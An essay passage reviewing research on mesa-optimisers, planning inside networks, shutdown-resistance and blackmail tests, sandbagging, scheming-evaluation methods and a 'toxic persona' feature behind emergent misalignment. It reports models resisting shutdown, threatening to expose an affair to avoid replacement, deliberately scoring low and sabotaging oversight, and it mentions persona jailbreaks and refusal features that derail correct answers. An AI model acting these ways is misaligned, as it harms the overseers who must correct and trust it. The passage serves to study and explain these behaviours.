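Three years later, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) reported a mesa-optimiser in in-context learning itself, a capability few people would have thought sinister. Gradient descent is the usual method for training a network, and it adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. The team, from ETH Zürich and Google, hypothesised that a transformer does something equivalent with the examples in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed.

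The simplest case is a rule of the form y = wx, where w is the slope of a line through the origin. With N examples, the error is

L(w) = (1/2N) · [(wx₁ − y₁)² + … + (wx_N − y_N)²]

Start from w = 0 and take one step of size η. The new slope is

w = (η/N) · (x₁y₁ + … + x_N y_N)

and the prediction for a new input x is this slope times x.

An attention layer can produce the same number. At the current position, it forms a query and compares it with a key from each example. It then adds up a value from each example, weighted by how well the key matches the query. In linear attention, a simplified version, the match is just the product of the two:

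output = value₁ · key₁ · query + … + value_N · key_N · query

If the layer's weights make the query equal to x, each key equal to xᵢ, and each value equal to (η/N)yᵢ, the output is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

With the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, gradient descent gives a slope of 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. The attention layer gets 0.2 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 1.2 from the first example and 0.2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 4.8 from the second, for the same total of 6.

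This is also a small least-squares fit. The slope with the least squared error is the sum of the xy products divided by the sum of the squares of x, or 10/5 = 2. A single step reaches it exactly only because 0.4 is the right step size for these points. For (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same step would give a slope of 4 and a prediction of 12 for an input of 3, twice the correct answer. The team's trained layers had a similar weakness. Their errors, like those of gradient descent, grew quickly when the inputs were larger than in training. The explanation therefore helps predict where the network will fail, whatever people call the mechanism.

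It is debatable whether a layer like this counts as an optimiser. It multiplies and adds, and the result matches the first step an optimiser would take, but it doesn't compare candidate slopes or calculate their errors. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search and an objective represented inside the system, so the single layer seems not to qualify. A deep network that improves its answer from layer to layer has a better claim to being an optimiser.

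### The evidence in real language models

In the 2022 experiments, the team trained small networks on artificial tasks much simpler than language, each with ten examples and ten numbers per input. A single layer of linear attention matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, both in its predictions and in how they responded to small changes in the input. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent, and the team had to add an adjustable parameter to the gradient descent algorithm to get a close match. The agreement was worse with standard attention, which uses a function called softmax to turn match scores into weights that add up to one.

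Some AI safety researchers who had hoped to learn how GPT models work were disappointed. They pointed out that a single linear layer can compute only a narrow range of functions. One step of gradient descent for fitting a straight line is among them, so the match is less surprising than it looks. An extra parameter also makes any algorithm easier to fit. The team had also trained its networks specifically to learn from examples, which nobody did with GPT-3.

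The tasks also differ. A model given the capitals of France, England and Spain can supply Germany's because it learned about Berlin in training, so this looks more like implicit inference than fitting a line. Anyone who thinks the model does this by gradient descent has to explain what it is fitting.

Another argument, made for language models directly, rewrites the formula for attention so that it looks like a gradient update. But the rewriting works for a simplified attention layer with any weights, so it applies equally to networks that learn from their prompts and networks that don't. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) identified a further difference between training a network and having it read a prompt. In training, the error passes backwards from the output, so the change to each layer depends on the layers after it, whereas during reading each layer has only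 the results of earlier layers to work with.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), the original team's next paper, answers some of these objections. The team trained networks only to predict the next item in sequences of numbers, each generated by a new random rule. Some of the networks used standard attention, and in these the first layer learned to join each item to the one before it, which in effect turned the sequence into a set of worked examples. Later layers improved the prediction in stages. As the sequences got longer, the error of a three-layer network fell almost exactly as it did for three steps of the team's refined version of gradient descent, and a seven-layer network matched seven steps. This time the team had tuned the algorithm to perform well, not to resemble the networks.

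These networks could also learn simple input–output rules from a prompt, although they had never trained on such prompts. Their performance dipped slightly after the first few examples and then improved, as sometimes happens in larger language models. The small networks' performance dipped because they paired every item with the next one, so they also treated each answer as a question and the following input as its answer.

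None of this extends to models trained on real text. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that the phenomenon still had to be studied outside their controlled experiments. In a 2023 talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald called the setting "very, very toyish".

The 2023 paper also notes that, given the right prior, the algorithm is equivalent to finding the most probable rule by Bayes' theorem. So in these networks, "a mesa-optimiser" and "implicit inference" are two names for the same calculation, and an analyst has no reason to change her estimate of the risk because one name is used instead of the other.

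### What would make an optimiser dangerous

The first consideration is what the objective refers to. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures generalise to the real world. The line fit's objective is to reduce the error on a few numbers in the prompt. If the network pursued it perfectly, it would produce an accurate prediction. Somebody might misuse that prediction, but the objective would not lead the network to interfere with anything outside the prompt.

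The danger also depends on what the optimiser chooses between. The line fit chooses a slope. An optimiser that used very similar mathematics to choose between messages to send to a company's staff, and scored them by how much money came back, could do a lot of damage.

The fitted slope lasts only as long as the prompt, so it can't support a strategy like the robot's, which requires an objective that survives changes to the weights. But an objective that lasts for only one prompt can still do harm if that prompt covers a week of work with access to a bank account. Saved notes can also carry an objective into later prompts, just as they can carry a role.

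### Plans inside game-playing networks

Clearer cases of goal-seeking come from networks that play games. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can ruin a level with one wrong push, since boxes can't be pulled. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of how the game works. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

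Simple formulas applied to the network's internal activity could predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended the routes from both ends at once and appeared to drop a route that turned out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made it stand still for the first five moves.

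To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. The researchers then changed its internal activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never enter, and the first step of the long route as its next move. After this change, the network took the long route and completed the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they changed. Random changes of a similar size had this effect only about 30% of the time. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts.

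This is much closer to the search that Hubinger and colleagues described than the line fit is. The network chooses actions based on where they will lead. The ordinary account of its training, that it learned by trial and error which moves earn a reward, is still true, but somebody who heard only that might have expected habits that would break down in an unfamiliar level. Bush and colleagues found examples of the network adapting its plans when walls appeared or vanished in the middle of a level. However, its objective concerns boxes on a grid and ends when the level does.

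In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that people use for more than research. The program normally combines a network with a separate search through possible moves. The researchers removed the search and examined the network alone, using puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not.

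For each puzzle, they also ran the network on a slightly altered board, then copied its internal activity for a single square from that run into the run on the original board. Doing this for the square where the player should move after the opponent's reply lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Doing it for the most influential unrelated square would have reduced 50% only to about 37%, on average. They could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy from part of the network's activity. The network was evidently using information about a future move to choose the present one.

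Yet a network that looks ahead doesn't always act on what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles in which the middle layers of the same network favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the last layers had shifted towards safer play. In 97% of the positions, the part of the network that predicts the result of the game rated the winning move above the one the network chose.

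When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. A tester who saw only its moves would have concluded that it couldn't solve these puzzles. The network had the capability to find the winning move but a strong propensity to play something else, and a fairly small intervention changed that propensity.

### Planning a rhyme

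Language models offer a harder test because they produce one token at a time. A model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet by improvising and finding a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the first study of this question, which examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

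The researchers found that, at the line break before the second line, the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. When they inserted a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", the model could still write a line that led up to it. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But the researchers found signs of a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

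A model that only predicts the next word can therefore still choose a word several places ahead. The plan is harmless because it concerns a rhyme and affects only one line. But its existence removes one reason people might have given for thinking that a text predictor can't work towards an outcome.

Maar and colleagues looked for the same ability in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In one case, this changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also gave the models second lines the models had written, with the first line and the final word removed. The models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the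 earlier words were already leading up to it. The researchers concluded that this kind of planning is universal, even in small models.

Other studies disagree about how many models plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no evidence of planning when Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completed the carrot couplet. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found little planning at the start of the second line, even in larger models, and found that activity associated with the end of a line appears about halfway through. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. Information about the coming rhyme was present at the line break, more clearly in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B depended on it there. The others kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with.

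These results may conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues often made their change at the last word of the first line. That would alter the rhyme whether the model had already chosen its ending or only looks back at that word as it writes. A model that keeps looking back could still favour words that make a rhyme easier, which would explain why its lines lead up to their endings. Both kinds of model can produce a good couplet, so a reader can't tell from the poem whether the model chose the last word before starting the line.

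## What happened when alarming behaviour was given an ordinary explanation and tested?

*Model Incrimination*, a paper on tracing the causes of alarming model behaviour, points out that behaviour alone can't establish that a model is misaligned, because confusion can lead to the same action. A model that ignores an order to stop may be acting to keep itself running, or it may have received two conflicting orders. Researchers can test the second, more ordinary explanation by rewriting the orders so that they no longer conflict and seeing whether the model then stops. Pfungst did much the same when he kept the horse Clever Hans from seeing his questioner.

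### How far an explanation can lower suspicion

Suppose that before a test, an analyst gives a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim of staying switched on, and a 30% chance that its instructions are ambiguous. The two are independent, either is enough to make the model ignore an order to stop, and nothing else would. The probability that it ignores the order is then

P(ignores) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.335

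If the model does ignore it, the probability of a hidden aim becomes

P(aim | ignores) = 0.05 / 0.335 ≈ 15%

The behaviour has tripled her estimate of the chance that the model has a hidden aim. She then rereads the instructions and finds they were ambiguous. The model would have ignored the order with or without a hidden aim, so the behaviour is no longer evidence for or against one, and her estimate returns to 5%. Statisticians call this explaining away.

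The analyst's estimate goes no lower because ambiguous instructions aren't evidence that the model lacks an aim. If a colleague misses a meeting, you may suspect that she wanted to avoid it. Learning that her train broke down removes the suspicion but doesn't show that she wanted to come. If the ambiguity would have produced the behaviour half the time, the analyst's estimate should fall only to about 10%.

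To get below 5%, she has to remove the ambiguity and run the test again. If a hidden aim alone would make the model ignore even a clear order, compliance rules the aim out. If a model with the aim would obey a clear order 40% of the time, compliance lowers her estimate to about 2%. If such a model would always obey a clear order, her estimate stays at 5%. Much of the disagreement about the best-known case is over which of these assumptions is right.

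### Models that did not comply with being shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models prevented the shutdown and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so often, and sometimes even when it had been instructed to comply.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for the cause. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning. Whenever the model was warned to comply but didn't, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least avoid losing its progress. The user had asked for the answers and the shutdown, but the model could not deliver both. The researchers then varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

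| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice came | 7% |
| In advance, that it must comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| That complying took priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7% overstates the model's resistance, because the researchers counted any other action as a failure, even handing in its answers early. Under the last three sets of instructions, o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, also complied in all 500 runs of each. A thousand runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

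The third version both set a priority and explained how to comply, so it changed two things at once. The last row is better evidence against a wish to survive, because the researchers kept the original wording and removed only the conflict. A model that wanted to keep running would have had as much reason to resist after the task as during it. But Gemini may not have treated the threat as real. It raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle in a third of its failures under the original instructions, and in 89% of the smaller number that remained after the advance warning.

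Palisade's own follow-up covered 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were not told to allow it. Telling them to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told explicitly to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

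Wording clearly matters a great deal, as the ordinary explanation predicts. When the Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's clearer wordings in its own test, they worked less well than the team's wordings. Other results fit the ordinary explanation less well. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, cites Palisade's finding that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. A system prompt outranks the user's messages, so moving the instruction there should have made its priority clearer. In a version of the test with a robot, which Palisade Research reported in February 2026, explicit instructions also reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

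Thorstad considers all this weak evidence that future models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, because it comes from one task with nothing serious at stake and the problem was largely limited to one model. Thorstad also cites the success of Google DeepMind's clearer instructions, but that study didn't test them on Grok 4, the most resistant model.

Researchers on both teams now largely agree that the models were trying to finish their task, and the Palisade researchers say they never claimed to have found a general drive to survive. A reader of the Google DeepMind study objected that this is exactly the kind of motive to worry about. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a model that thinks ahead will find a reason to avoid shutdown whatever it is working on. On this view, the clearer instruction outweighed that reason without removing it, and nobody can write such an instruction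 for every harmful shortcut a model might find.

A model may resist a shutdown because it would interrupt its current task, or because training has taught it to preserve itself whenever it can. One reply to this objection was that the first tendency is enough to explain every result. The reader answered that the first tendency turns into the second as models apply the same reasoning to more tasks. The reader believes that a model can have the second tendency and still obey a clear order, so its obedience is little evidence that the tendency is absent.

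The ordinary explanation lowers one of the four factors of risk, propensity, and only in some settings. It makes a standing wish to survive less likely, and it gives reason to expect less resistance where instructions are clear or nothing conflicts with the shutdown. It gives no reason to expect less resistance where instructions conflict with the shutdown, which can easily happen when an agent is halfway through a job. The model's ability to interfere is unchanged, and so is its opportunity, which depends, as *The Law of Stop* explains, on what the program running the model permits. The chance that somebody stops a harm in time may even be lower than it seemed, because an operator who needs to halt a faulty agent may not have written an instruction that ranks shutdown above everything else. Google DeepMind's researchers call this accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the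 model intended.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) gave models access to the email of a fictional company. The messages showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The scenario left models only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, so these figures don't show how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

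The Jerusalem Post reports that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that a situation was real. This is evidence against the explanation that they recognised a test and played along, because in that case they should have blackmailed less when they thought the situation was real. It is weaker evidence than a removal test would provide, because the researchers did not choose which runs would lead a model to that conclusion, and something else about those runs could have influenced both the conclusion and the blackmail.

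*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) came closer to a removal test. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to accept facts stated in its prompt, then told it that the mailbox in the blackmail scenario was a live company account. It blackmailed in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared, compared with 13 of 120 without the statement. That is no clear change, but it is weak evidence, because the model had called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs to begin with, so there was hardly any suspicion to remove.

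The same study weakens another ordinary explanation, that the models were only obeying an instruction to pursue some goal at all costs. This version of the scenario gave the model no goal by default, and Qwen3.6-27B without the extra training still blackmailed in 121 of 240 runs.

A more promising explanation is that the models followed the cues of a story. An AI that faces replacement and discovers a secret is a familiar plot, and a model that infers a character from its context may continue the plot as expected. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's later search for the cause. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training was largely to blame because it was almost entirely ordinary chat, without tool use. In an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what its pre-training text had led it to expect of an AI in such a plot.

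Experiments support this explanation. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The team also tried to change the model's expectations by training a base model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, not specifically about blackmail, and then giving it general chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories. In another experiment, training on a larger collection that combined such stories with documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

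This is good evidence that expectations from pre-training contributed to the blackmail, though the documents also taught the model directly how it ought to behave, so they did more than remove a cause. Kutasov and colleagues also doubt that reward-based training taught the model to blackmail, partly because its behaviour kept improving during such training. But the training in that experiment targeted harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about the much larger share of training that rewards models for completing tasks.

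Knowing the cause did not make the remedy obvious. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in three tests, and the average rate of misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. The team matched that result with one twenty-eighth as much text by using examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

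A low score can be misleading if developers have trained the model on something close to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike them. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5's zero is weak evidence because Anthropic also trained it on such scenarios. The later models' zeros are more informative because Anthropic didn't train them this way, although a model whose training data describes the test may recognise it.

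The story explanation makes it less likely that models carry a wish to survive into every conversation, so it should lower an analyst's estimate of propensity for offices whose email lacks the cues of a thriller. Where the cues do appear, the propensity is as high as the tests found. Real offices can contain these cues, since employees have affairs and companies replace their software. The explanation doesn't change the model's ability to write a threat or its opportunity to send one. Anthropic's new training, by contrast, lowered the propensity itself. On this evidence, the idea that the models knew they were being tested is no reason to lower the estimate of any factor, and if anything is a reason to trust low rates less.

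### What makes such a test convincing

The most detailed criticism of this research came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its makers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed hours of video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

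Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs instead of relying on examples, to compare it with a control condition, and to define clearly what would count as scheming. They also object to words like "pretend" where an experiment doesn't justify them. For the shutdown studies, they suggest a control with conflicting instructions but no threat. If a model also wavers when it is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better, then its wavering between a task and a shutdown might only be what models do when their instructions conflict.

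That control would be a good test of the ordinary explanation, but a positive result wouldn't make the two kinds of wavering equally harmless, because an operator who can't stop an agent may lose far more than a diner who gets the wrong dessert. Summerfield and colleagues accept that a capability to scheme creates some risk even without the propensity, but they consider it a lesser risk because people can tell a compliant model what to do.

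One researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies agreed that claims about propensity need controls, since a suitable prompt can produce almost any behaviour. But the blackmail study was designed to find failures in safety training, and a single failure is enough to disprove the claim that a model always behaves as intended. The researcher also defended words like "believe" and "want". If a model is playing a character, these words describe the character, which is what users deal with.

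Removing only the proposed cause of a behaviour is hard, because a new prompt usually changes several things. *Why Did My Model Do That?* recommends changing the prompt or the setting as by far the most effective way to check an explanation, but warns that it can be hard to tell what the change altered. In an example from *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), DeepSeek R1 read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, and it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the developers wanted a low score, because they had written that they wanted to determine whether it could be deployed. When the researchers clarified what the developers wanted, R1's rate fell to 4.2% and o3's fell from 31.6% to 0%.

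They concluded that confusion explained the low scores. But one of their revisions also moved the warning about high scores to the end of a longer document, with a note saying the developers had removed the warning so that models wouldn't see it. A model that had been underperforming in order to be deployed might have stopped because it attended less to the warning.

Researchers can also mislead themselves when they build the scenario. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) imagine a researcher who threatens a model with replacement, sees no bad behaviour, and keeps adjusting the scenario until she does. If she then removes the threat, the rate of bad behaviour will probably fall even if the threat itself had no effect, because almost any change to a scenario tuned this way would lower it. Adjusting an instruction until a model complies can create the reverse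 problem. The Google DeepMind team guarded against this by testing its final wording on o3 and o4-mini.

Järviniemi and colleagues, who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, registered their plan in advance and tuned their 11 scenarios on random combinations of conditions. They then varied 12 features independently across 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. Six of the features, such as a threat of replacement, should affect a model that is working towards an outcome. The other six, such as the date or an instruction to consult humans, don't change what the model could gain.

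Each group accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour that the features explained. Giving the model a goal, or making its goal conflict with what the humans wanted, multiplied the odds of bad behaviour by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. When these two features had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Explicitly telling the model not to do things that humans would disapprove of also had a large effect.

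The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, concludes that earlier alarming examples were partly signs of genuine misalignment. The paper it summarises is more cautious and, by its own account, offers no direct evidence on such deeper questions. In one scenario, for instance, failing to send an email the user had requested counted as bad behaviour, and recent Claude models often failed because they asked the user for clarification first.

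The models misbehaved about as often when it would achieve nothing as when it would work. A model pursuing an outcome should misbehave less when doing so wouldn't help, so this is some evidence that the models responded more to prominent features of the scenario than to the likely results. But the clues about whether misbehaving would work were subtle, and the models may have missed them.

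## When does knowing the mechanism help people reduce the risk?

When researchers find that conflicting instructions made a model ignore an order to shut down, an analyst can lower her estimate of how often it will resist elsewhere. An operator can lower the risk itself by rewriting the instructions. Knowing the mechanism can also help people predict where a model will go wrong, detect problems that don't show in its answers, and change the internal activity that causes them.

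### Predicting mistakes from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned from GPT-4's training in text prediction that it would have trouble with unlikely answers. They compared this to studying an animal through the problems it evolved to solve. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds in the ground and have to find them again, so a biologist would expect them to have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. Experiments have confirmed this.

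One of their tests used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". The most likely messages were sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make less likely messages, the team substituted improbable words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and for the least likely it also shuffled the words. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most likely messages and 13% of the least likely.

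Bayes' rule shows why this might happen:

P(answer | code) is proportional to P(code | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well an answer fits the code, and the second measures how common the answer is in ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, every wrong answer has a first factor of zero, so the second makes no difference. An imperfect decoder can't rule out every wrong answer, so the second factor matters. Suppose the code seems to fit the right sentence ten times as well as a particular wrong one. If the two sentences are equally common, the right one has a probability of 91%, but if the wrong one is 50 times as common, that falls to 17%.

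The team also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. Internet forum users often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, while a shift of 12 is more than 100 times rarer. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The explanation helps people predict both when mistakes will occur and what they will look like. Because the model tends to produce likely text, its wrong answers may read well, and a user who doesn't check them may not notice the errors.

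Training for reasoning has reduced these problems without eliminating them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on the common and rare tasks in the original tests, but those may have been too easy to reveal a difference. When the team made a sorting task harder by using only words that began with the letter i, o1 was clearly better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

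When forming acronyms, o1 was right 100% of the time using the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time using the second letters, but the second task took it far more tokens. These results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in late-2026 models. The 2023 paper warned that its figures might not apply even to other versions of the same models.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would find some tasks harder, but didn't claim that models couldn't do them, so their explanation is no reason to rule out a dangerous capability. The explanation is more useful to someone who relies on a model for work such as copying serial numbers, where the right answer is often an improbable string. She can check those answers more carefully or use a conventional program instead. McCoy and colleagues also suggest combining models with components that don't depend on probability, such as ones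 that run Python code.

People can also use knowledge of a weakness to make a model more capable. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method of generating better instructions for models. Earlier work had found that models struggled with uncommon ciphers, so the paper examined the results for each cipher shift separately. The method generally helped most with the less common shifts, though for a shift of 10 it improved Llama 3.1 405B and made GPT-4o worse. Such improvements help users who need reliable answers, but they also remove some protection for anyone who had been counting on models to be bad at unusual codes.

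### A feature that researchers could adjust

Anyone who knows the cipher can check a decoded message. Emergent misalignment is harder to notice, because a model trained on insecure code may behave well until someone asks a question that triggers the misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of this misalignment.

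As a model processes each token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which is the layer's activity. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, or direction, and each a measures how strongly that pattern is present. Nearly all the a's are zero at any moment. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a feature and work out what it represents mainly by reading the texts in which it is strongest. The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features.

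The team trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. It asked the original model and the retrained ones the same 44 questions, including what they would do as ruler of the world, and kept the 1,000 features that had grown most in strength. It then tested whether each of these affected behaviour by changing the original model's activity directly:

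new activity = old activity + s × d

A positive s raises the feature and a negative s lowers it. A large enough change will make any model produce nonsense, so the team limited s so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. It kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misbehaviour.

The most powerful feature, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, was strongest in speech by morally questionable characters. It was also strong in prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by asking it to adopt a persona. Raising it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and lowering it suppressed misbehaviour in the models with bad training. These changes in the answers are much better evidence that the feature causes misbehaviour than its increase during training alone, because a feature could have grown stronger without affecting the answers.

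Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, and they had different effects. Raising the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not lead to more factual errors, while raising a satire feature did produce factual errors. An engineer who lowered only the toxic persona feature might leave other kinds of misbehaviour in place.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found something similar by a simpler method. As Wang and colleagues describe it, Soligo's team subtracted a model's average activity during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones, which gave them a direction in the model's activity. Adding this direction to a well-behaved model made it misbehave, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them behave better. Nadaf reports that models that had gone through separate bad training had nearly the same direction.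 Nadaf also extracted a related structure from a model before any bad training. That supports the view that such training strengthens a character the model already has, so researchers could know what to measure before anything goes wrong.

### Warning and repair

The toxic persona feature sometimes became stronger before the model's answers showed a problem. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misbehaviour appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already noticeably stronger at 5%. The feature was also stronger in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but further tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

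The usefulness of such a warning depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 newly trained models are misaligned and that ordinary tests catch 12 of them. If the feature identifies six of the other eight, only two will go undetected. But if it also gives a false alarm for 3% of the 980 aligned models, the developer will have to investigate about 35 models to find those six. The feature separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly in the team's comparison, but that covered a limited set of models with similar training, so the error rates for other models could be quite different.

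After GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, only about 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring its misalignment score down to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of good health advice, which had nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5%, but the model that received it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal even after longer retraining.

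Someone who had never looked inside the model could have tried the same retraining, but the early warning and the direct adjustment both required finding the feature. The persona explanation does make the retraining's success less surprising, because a few good examples might be enough to weaken a character that bad examples had strengthened.

These benefits came from being able to measure and change the mechanism, not from the mechanism being ordinary. If the team had found a hidden plan instead, and had been able to measure and suppress it in the same way, the developer would have gained just as much control. But if the cause had been a familiar process spread across a million features, with no practical way to adjust it, knowing about it would have reduced the risk much less.

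### Where an explanation runs out

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was relatively easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, could produce it at will, and were comparing models before and after a short, narrow course of training. The toxic persona feature was among the 100 that had grown most on the training examples, a ranking that didn't depend on the 44 test questions. But they still used the questions to show that the feature affected behaviour, and they don't know how well their approach would work for misbehaviour nobody had anticipated.

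Even a good explanation may account for only part of a behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions. When the researchers added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They found that harm-detection features were interacting with refusal features, which drew the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, still short of the original 100%.

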